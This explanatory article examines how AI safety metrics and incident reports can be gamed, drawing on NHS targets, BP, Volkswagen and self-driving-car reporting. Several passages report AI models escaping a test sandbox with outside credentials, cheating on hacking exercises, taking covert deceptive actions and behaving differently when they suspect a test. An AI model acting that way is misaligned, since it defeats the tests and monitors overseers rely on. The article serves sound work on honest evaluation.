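# Gaming of AI safety metrics, and how to keep incident reports honest

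## What is an AI safety metric, and what does gaming it mean?

An AI safety metric is a figure used to judge how safe an AI system or its developer is. Examples include the share of test scenarios in which a model broke a rule, the number of failures a company recorded in six months, and the proportion of a model's work that a monitoring program checks. Outsiders rely on these figures because they can rarely inspect leading models themselves, but the companies being judged produce most of the figures. Gaming a metric means improving the reported figure without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and it also arises outside AI, for example when managers pay programmers by the line of code.

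### Three kinds of figure, and who uses them

Test results are the most familiar kind of safety metric. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

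Incident counts record events outside testing in which a system caused harm or broke the limits set for it. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. Readers can't tell from the number of reports how many such events took place.

Process figures describe the safeguards rather than the model's behaviour. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools). CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports the researchers' estimate that, at the time, 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or an equally or more powerful model was eligible for monitoring. A process figure like this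 does not show whether a monitor would have caught misbehaviour in the eligible traffic.

Regulators are entitled to some of these numbers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the few laws that require developers to report incidents: the EU's AI Act, a California statute and, from 2027, one in New York. Customers use test results to choose between models, and until recently they had few results other than the developers' own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests in December 2026, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that a firm that hosts an open model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

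Investors read about AI risk in company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

Developers also use these figures to decide what to release and with which safeguards, so a flattering figure can mislead the company that produced it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one, and it kept the previous version's biological safeguards. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misbehaviour while a model is in training and uses them in deciding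 whether to continue, change or pause the run.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

OpenAI's account calls its tests "proxies" because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. Two laws describe what tends to happen to proxies once something depends on them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who was more concerned with people, held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Most people know both ideas through Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

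A measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably had this idea before Goodhart, and draws two tasks for metric designers from their work. They must find a measure close to the real goal, and stop the people it rewards from exploiting whatever gap remains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI companies, focuses mainly on that exploitation when it defines Goodhart's law as actors optimising for compliance targets instead of the outcomes behind them.

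### Four ways a metric comes apart from its goal

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use "regulator" to mean whoever makes choices based on the metric, which could be a government or a developer choosing which model to release.

The **regressional** effect arises because any measured score is the true quantity plus some error, so whoever selects the best scores also selects lucky errors. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would break the rules in 5% of cases, and tests each on 200 scenarios. The versions will average ten violations, but the luckiest will typically show about five. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the model looks twice as safe as it is. Nobody has cheated, and any inexact metric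 will have this effect to some degree.

How much damage this does depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results showing that selecting hard on the metric still helps when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with higher scores going with worse outcomes.

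**Extremal.** A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may fail in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear. PropensityBench, a test by the company Scale, the University of Maryland and others, shows something similar in models. It offers an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works, then raises the pressure. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that without pressure, OpenAI's o3 made unsafe choices 2.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Under maximum pressure the rate rose to 10.5%, and it reached 40.3% when the testers also gave the harmful tool an innocent name. A customer who picked o3 for its low rate without pressure would have learned little about how it behaves under pressure. This example fits the definition only loosely, because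 the testers changed the conditions. In the strict case, the pursuit of a high score itself pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions.

**Causal.** The regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. If a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, their scores rise on every test but become a worse measure of what they know. In 2025 OpenAI and its partner Apollo Research trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI adds that the models may have become better at recognising tests. To the extent that they did, the training lowered the measured rate without making the models more honest.

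In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals reacts to the metric. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In AI safety, a regulator that ranked developers by number of incidents would give each of them a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

Whether a case is causal or adversarial depends on who is judging whom. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a teacher who alters grades counts as the regulator in one setting and as the regulated party in another. An AI developer is both at once. It is a regulator that may be fooling itself when it trains against its own test to improve the model, and a regulated party with an interest in the result when it shows the same score to a government. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, uses the four variants to organise the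 literature without claiming that the failures share a single cause, which is sensible because several variants can affect the same score.

### Gaming, and three things that resemble it

A safety figure can be wrong, or right and misleading, for reasons that carry very different blame.

Honest mismeasurement is the most common and least blameworthy way for a safety metric to be wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises and found that all of them sometimes cheated, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are probably too low, but the institute disclosed this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute asked readers to treat the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

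A developer can game a metric without saying anything false. The developer with twenty versions has mismeasured if it quotes the luckiest score because it has not thought about luck. It has gamed the metric if it understands the effect, keeps retesting until it gets a good score, and publishes that score without the other runs, even though the published number is a true record of a real test. When an operator (the organisation whose safety is in question) produces figures mainly to look safe, the practice is metric theatre. An honest error can also become gaming if the operator later learns of the flaw and keeps the metric because the flaw makes its results look better.

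False reporting is simpler, because the operator just states a figure that it knows is untrue. The law usually treats this more severely, but it doesn't always require a literal lie. Allmendinger and colleagues note that US companies can be liable for misleading half-truths in their securities filings as well as for false statements, and a selective safety figure might count as a half-truth if it mattered to investors.

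The remaining case has no close parallel in older industries. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. But *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that an AI model can come to behave differently under test without any engineer intending it. Anthropic's newest models are an example. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, Help Net Security reports. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction in which this shifted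 the results.

The complaint is fair, but test awareness alone is a poor explanation for the low sandbox figure. Two Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had almost the same awareness rate in the audits (35% and 36%), but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. The comparison is rough because awareness and sandbox behavior were measured in different tests. Awareness also doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI found that models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use.

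### What a count of incidents leaves out

Incident counts have a weakness of their own, which a line of arithmetic makes plain:

reported incidents = real events × detection share × reporting share

The detection share is the fraction of real events that the operator notices, and the reporting share is the fraction of those noticed events that it reports. As an example, two imaginary developers have agents that work the same number of hours.

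| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 100 | 200 |
| Detection share | 80% | 20% |
| Events noticed | 80 | 40 |
| Reporting share | 90% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 72 | 20 |
| Events missing from the record | 28 | 180 |

Developer B has twice as many events as A and hides half of those it notices, yet its public count is less than a third of A's. A regulator, customer or investor who relied on the count would favour B, the more dangerous and less candid company. The count also rises when a company improves its monitoring. If B doubled its detection share to 40%, it would report 40 incidents instead of 20, with no change in the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, identifies this bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their platforms, because companies that invest more in detection find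 more violations. Penalties for bad news can also reduce the share of detected events that companies report.

To recover the real number of events, a reader would have to divide the count by the two shares, which the count alone does not supply. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which studies how to detect systemic harm from the reports of individuals, points out that nobody can estimate reporting rates directly from the reports, so other evidence is needed. Allmendinger and colleagues used public databases built largely from news coverage. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. This figure is not strictly a reporting share, because companies need only disclose what would matter to an investor, and the databases contain only events that somebody made public. Dividing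 the count by the shares also assumes that every report is true and that nobody reports the same event twice, which real complaint systems cannot guarantee.

Even a complete count would need a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count combines how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Suppose that A's agents had worked for one million hours and B's for four million. A would then have had 100 events per million hours and B only 50, so B would be safer per hour of work. But the reported rates would be 72 per million hours for A and 5 for B, which would exaggerate B's advantage from twofold to more than fourteenfold. A denominator corrects for the amount of activity, but not for differences in the share of events that are detected and reported.

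An incident metric also depends on whether it counts database entries or individual instances. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but they estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a single entry can summarise many conversations.

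Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a stable bias cancels out in comparisons between periods. AI developers would find it hard to keep the bias stable, since they keep changing their monitoring and their criteria for what to report. Reporting delays also distort trends. Databases often list an incident under the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event, so the latest period tends to show fewer incidents than occurred. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a method from epidemiology that estimates the usual delay and corrects the recent counts for reports that have yet to arrive.

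## What happened when other industries turned safety numbers into targets?

Hospitals, oil refineries and carmakers came under pressure to produce good safety figures well before AI developers did. A standard economic model of such pressure, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), describes a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for measured results encourages the worker to try harder, but also to spend less time on the unmeasured duties. Their first example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods of worse quality, or stop looking after shared machines.

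In the model, the worker divides effort among the tasks, and t stands for the list of amounts. The effort costs the worker C(t) and brings the employer a benefit B(t). The employer sees only imprecise signals of the effort, such as test scores, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus rate for each signal, with α standing for the list of rates. The best contract makes this quantity as large as possible:

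joint gain = B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The last term is the loss from making the worker's pay depend partly on luck. It grows with the bonus rates, the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the errors in the signals (Σ).

The employer sets the rates, and the worker then decides how much effort to put into each task. Suppose the worker cares how many hours the job takes but not which tasks fill them. Even a small bonus on a measured task can then draw all the effort away from an unmeasured one, because the worker earns more by switching without working longer. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer could measure one of them accurately. This result assumes that people on a fixed wage still do a fair amount of work, which is more plausible in some jobs than in others.

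Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should offer a weaker bonus for a task when the other tasks competing for the worker's attention are harder to measure. Employers can also restrict the competing activities by rule, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The model also includes effort that changes the measured result without benefiting the employer, such as manipulating accounts. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

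### English ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 1996 the National Health Service (NHS) in England expected ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. The government then began to publish a star rating for every NHS organisation, which combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score. Managers with poor scores faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. The eight-minute target became a key part of the ambulance ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70% of these calls in time.

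*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared improvements like this one with inspectors' findings. The Commission for Health Improvement, a health inspectorate, found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses tapers off unevenly as the minutes pass. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that someone had changed the times of calls answered between eight and nine minutes to meet the limit. Auditors can test for this clustering statistically.

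A service could also improve its figure without changing any recorded times. The share of emergency calls that services logged as category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so their figures covered very different sets of patients. The rules were unclear about when the clock started. Critics alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the overall percentage while rural patients waited longer. The resulting figure would be accurate, and such a shift is close to what the multitask model predicts.

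Hospitals responded to targets in similar ways. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident they could see them within the four-hour limit, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In the gravest case, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

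In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. Nobody knows the overall rate, because no one audited the data systematically and most of the evidence was found by chance. Bevan and Hood write that a suspicious person might see the lack of audits as deliberate, since good figures also suited the government. They found a precedent in the Soviet Union, where the officials who supervised factories were judged by the same output figures as the factories, and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

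### The injury rate at Texas City

An accurate safety figure can mislead just as badly if it measures the wrong hazard. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. Personal injuries are frequent enough to give a usable yearly rate, but explosions are too rare. A site can also reduce falls without maintaining its alarms, vents and pressure systems any better. In 2007, a panel commissioned by BP and led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its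 US refineries. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigator of industrial accidents, reached much the same conclusion that year about BP's Texas City refinery. It also reported that the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme in 2003 and 2004.

This could happen without anyone falsifying records, because BP measured and rewarded one kind of safety and treated the result as evidence of another. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in small, frequent failures as evidence about rare, severe ones. The Board asked the industry to agree on indicators that measure process safety directly, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010.

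### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass a laboratory emissions test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. This makes the test repeatable but also easy to recognise. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained that the company's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

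Issues in Science and Technology describes this as a company adapting to the measurement regime instead of to the goal behind it. Volkswagen's test accurately measured the right pollutant, unlike the figure at Texas City, which covered the wrong thing, so repeating the test more carefully would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year. The company offered technical excuses and a recall, and admitted the truth only after the EPA made clear that it would not approve the next year's diesel models.

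### California's count of disengagements

Self-driving cars have the longest record of compulsory safety reporting of any AI system. Since 2014 California has required companies that test them on public roads to report "disengagements", when the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Journalists often divided miles by disengagements to rank the companies, although the department warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

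One difficulty was the definition of a disengagement. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a deactivation if the technology had failed or if safe operation required it, and each company had to decide what safe operation required. A cautious company that told its drivers to take over early could therefore report more disengagements than a careless one with worse software. Companies also chose where to test, and a car has fewer chances to fail in a quiet suburb than in a city centre. The reports left out simulations, private roads and testing in other states. They also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company's best-developed service could drop out of the reports when it began to carry the public.

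California has now replaced disengagement reports, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the reports as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the old definition. If companies also read the rule differently, that alone would have made their counts hard to compare.

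Under the new rule, a company must report each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Stakeholders had argued for this measure, partly to avoid the burden of reporting harmless deactivations. It should produce a cleaner figure, but it still relies on the company to decide why the driver took over. A company need not count a takeover that it attributes to the driver's caution. The new counts will probably be lower than the old ones even if the cars drive no better.

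Other parts of the rule limit this discretion. Companies must report every such malfunction to the California DMV, even if their own simulations predict that the car would have coped. Reports are monthly instead of annual, and a company with nothing to report must say so. The department can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure. Companies must also report miles driven, driverless cars that become stuck, and hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. These duties began 120 days after the regulations took effect.

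The braking measure leaves little room for interpretation. It counts any event in which the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. But a company could lower the count by making its cars brake more gently, even when they need to brake hard. Crash reports would help to reveal this, so it is useful to read the braking and crash figures together.

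In April 2026, California approved autonomous vehicle regulations that let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department can therefore respond to a bad report without suspending the company's permit.

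### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, shows why a complete count of crashes may not be enough. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise reported the crash to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but its first written reports omitted the dragging. Cruise met California officials the day after the crash. The state's motor vehicle department later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection, and had decided to rely on the video to show the dragging instead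 of mentioning it. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise in September 2024 for the incomplete reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Both penalties were for the company's account of the crash, not the crash itself. A tally of reported crashes would have included this one from the start but left out the most important fact about the car's behaviour, that it had started moving again with a person underneath it.

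### The federal crash reports

Cruise had filed those reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version dates from 2025, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes its requirements. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or sent to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. The rule covers fully automated cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a human's supervision. Companies with fully automated cars must also report any crash after which a vehicle is towed, and file monthly reports of many lesser crashes, such as those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

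Two details make the order harder to evade. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the software hand control to a human just before impact. The duty to report begins when a company learns of an alleged crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

The order is less useful for judging how safe a company is. NHTSA calls it an early-warning system for defects and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Companies don't have to report near misses or the total miles their fleets drive. The 2025 changes removed some minor crashes from the reports, so a fall in the count since then may partly reflect the new rules. Unlike California, NHTSA no longer asks for a report when a company has had no crashes in a month, so an empty month in the federal record could mean either that the company had no crashes to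 report or that it failed to report them.

When commenters asked for independent verification of the reports, NHTSA declined, saying it would add cost and delay. The agency looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news coverage and complaints. This is a reasonable way to catch missing reports of crashes on public streets, which leave witnesses and damaged vehicles. It would work less well for an AI agent that broke its limits inside a developer's network, where the developer may hold the only record.

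In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting crash reports required by the order months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the federal data listed 14 crashes involving the company's robotaxis in Austin. But Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its reports as confidential business information, and NHTSA redacts such material while the claim stands.

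The accounts later became public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports TechCrunch's finding that remote human operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the safety monitor asked for help, and the operator who took over sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. Anyone who had seen only the count might have blamed the software for a crash a person caused, and missed a risk in Tesla's use of remote drivers. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which will reopen the question of what companies must disclose.

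### What the targets achieved

Targets improved some services despite the gaming. In 2002, 23% of patients in English emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 that had fallen to 5.3%, even though more people were using the departments, and auditors found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. Waits for planned hospital treatment fell too. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. A London School of Economics account of Bevan's research treats the contrast with Wales as a natural experiment, but notes that English hospitals and ambulance services had also gamed their ratings.

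Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much emergency departments really improved. In 2002–03, official figures showed most hospital trusts dealing with 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Hospitals could not edit the patients' answers, so the eight-point rise in the survey figure suggests a real improvement. The remaining 19-point gap suggests that the official figure still overstated the hospitals' performance, although patients may also have misjudged how long they waited.

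The ambulance figures are harder to interpret. Shaving a minute off some recorded response times is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 40% to nearly 70% at the slowest services. Changes in which calls counted as category A, or in when the clock started, could explain more of it. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported progress was real. Bevan was later more favourable, arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care. His opponent in that debate, James Gubb, thought they had distracted from underlying problems that mattered to patients.

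The two positions are compatible, because a target can speed up ambulances and still harm eye patients it does not cover. Even in 2006, Bevan and Hood warned critics who wanted to abolish targets that the alternatives, such as direct orders from the centre, also had well-known failings.

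## How can an AI developer's safety figures improve while its models get no safer?

Unlike an English ambulance service, which could alter its recorded times but not decide what the target measured, an AI developer can usually decide what its safety figures measure. Developers choose which tests to run and how, which results to publish and, often, what score counts as acceptable. Any of these choices can improve a published figure without making the model any safer, and few of them require bad faith. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the same evaluations serve as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation.

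### Tests that rise with general ability

A developer can show progress on safety by choosing tests that any more capable model would do better on. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common such tests were. They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, using a dozen standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. In their notation, B is the table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the set of weights that best captures how the models differ:

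capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings matched exactly, while a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

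| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

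The ability tests themselves correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a better score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA is weak evidence of anything except greater capability. A company that published those two scores and left out sycophancy would have reported improvement with almost every release.

Sometimes the formula used to score a test matters more than the test itself. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On the same set of questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term improves when the model gets more answers right.

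Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind used an unsuitable test to measure safety. The bias test BBQ asks ambiguous questions, to which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and versions with enough added information to settle the answer. BBQ includes the second kind for comparison, to check ordinary question answering. Scores on it rise with capability (a correlation of 76.8%), yet Google DeepMind presented them as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and write that developers can exploit such confusion "intentionally or not". They offer no evidence that anyone at Google DeepMind meant to mislead.

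An improvement on a safety test can be real even when scores on the test correlate with capability. A model that makes fewer medical errors is safer for patients who consult it, whatever the cause. But the developer would have got that improvement anyway by building a larger model, and the model's greater ability also makes it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good.

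In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Elon Musk's company xAI uses it on its Grok models, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the procedure. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and checks whether the two answers agree. Knowing more facts gives a model no direct advantage, because the test compares what the model says with what it believes.

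### Testing many versions and publishing the best

The best-documented case of selective publication concerns a ranking of quality, not safety. Chatbot Arena shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

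The advantage grows with the number of versions. If all 27 had been equally good, and the errors in their scores had followed a bell curve, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so choosing the best would have brought some real improvement too. New votes on the chosen version would make it possible to separate that improvement from the error.

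Intent is easier to infer here than with an ill-chosen test, because a company knows when it has submitted 27 versions. Singh and colleagues describe "willful engagement" by a handful of providers. But the Arena's organisers permitted the practice, and comparing versions is a normal part of building a model. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the problems may have built up gradually as the organisers made concessions to large companies. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with those companies and had submitted its own models. They want the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time.

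A developer can also choose which comparisons to publish. In the Grok 4.20 system card, xAI compares the new model with the older Grok 4 on honesty, sycophancy and overconfidence, and most of those figures improved. For AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud, xAI reports that Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests but gives no earlier model's figure. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for an earlier Grok model, lists 8% for that model. If xAI ran both tests the same way, the rate nearly quadrupled, which the new card does not show.

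That does not prove concealment. Elsewhere in the card, xAI reports that Grok 4.20 is easier to misuse than Grok 4 through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. When those instructions encouraged misuse, the violation rate in xAI's audit was 32%, up from 16% for Grok 4.

### Results from before or after the safeguards

Developers can test a model before or after they add mitigations. The first test shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed the mitigations, and the second shows how well they work. Suppose an old model could answer 40 out of 100 dangerous questions before mitigations and complied with 10% of dangerous requests after them, while its successor can answer 80 and complies with 8%. A company that publishes only the compliance rate reports an improvement, even though someone who bypasses the mitigations can now get answers to twice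 as many of the questions.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that most developers reported safety tests either with safeguards or without them, but not both. According to the paper, OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had published results only for versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, while Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. DeepSeek had published no safety tests of R1.

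Bowen and colleagues tested four released models to show why both figures matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions that test for potentially dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough for a model to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
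|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A report on knowledge alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. If the report had covered only refusals, o1 would have looked level with Gemini, although o1 had far more knowledge that someone could use after stealing the model or getting past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues set the thresholds between safe and unsafe at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and say both were arbitrary. They describe inconsistent reporting, which could result from the lack of a common standard rather than an intent to deceive.

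Some practices have improved since. xAI now publishes both kinds of result, and reports that before safeguards Grok 4.20 correctly answered 91% of the biology questions and 90% of the chemistry questions in the same family of tests. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the policy in force when the company released Grok 4.20, requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the system card, xAI writes that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests" of this kind, but it doesn't give the rate, so readers can't check whether the model meets that requirement.

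### The number of attempts an attacker gets

Attackers rarely stop after one refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

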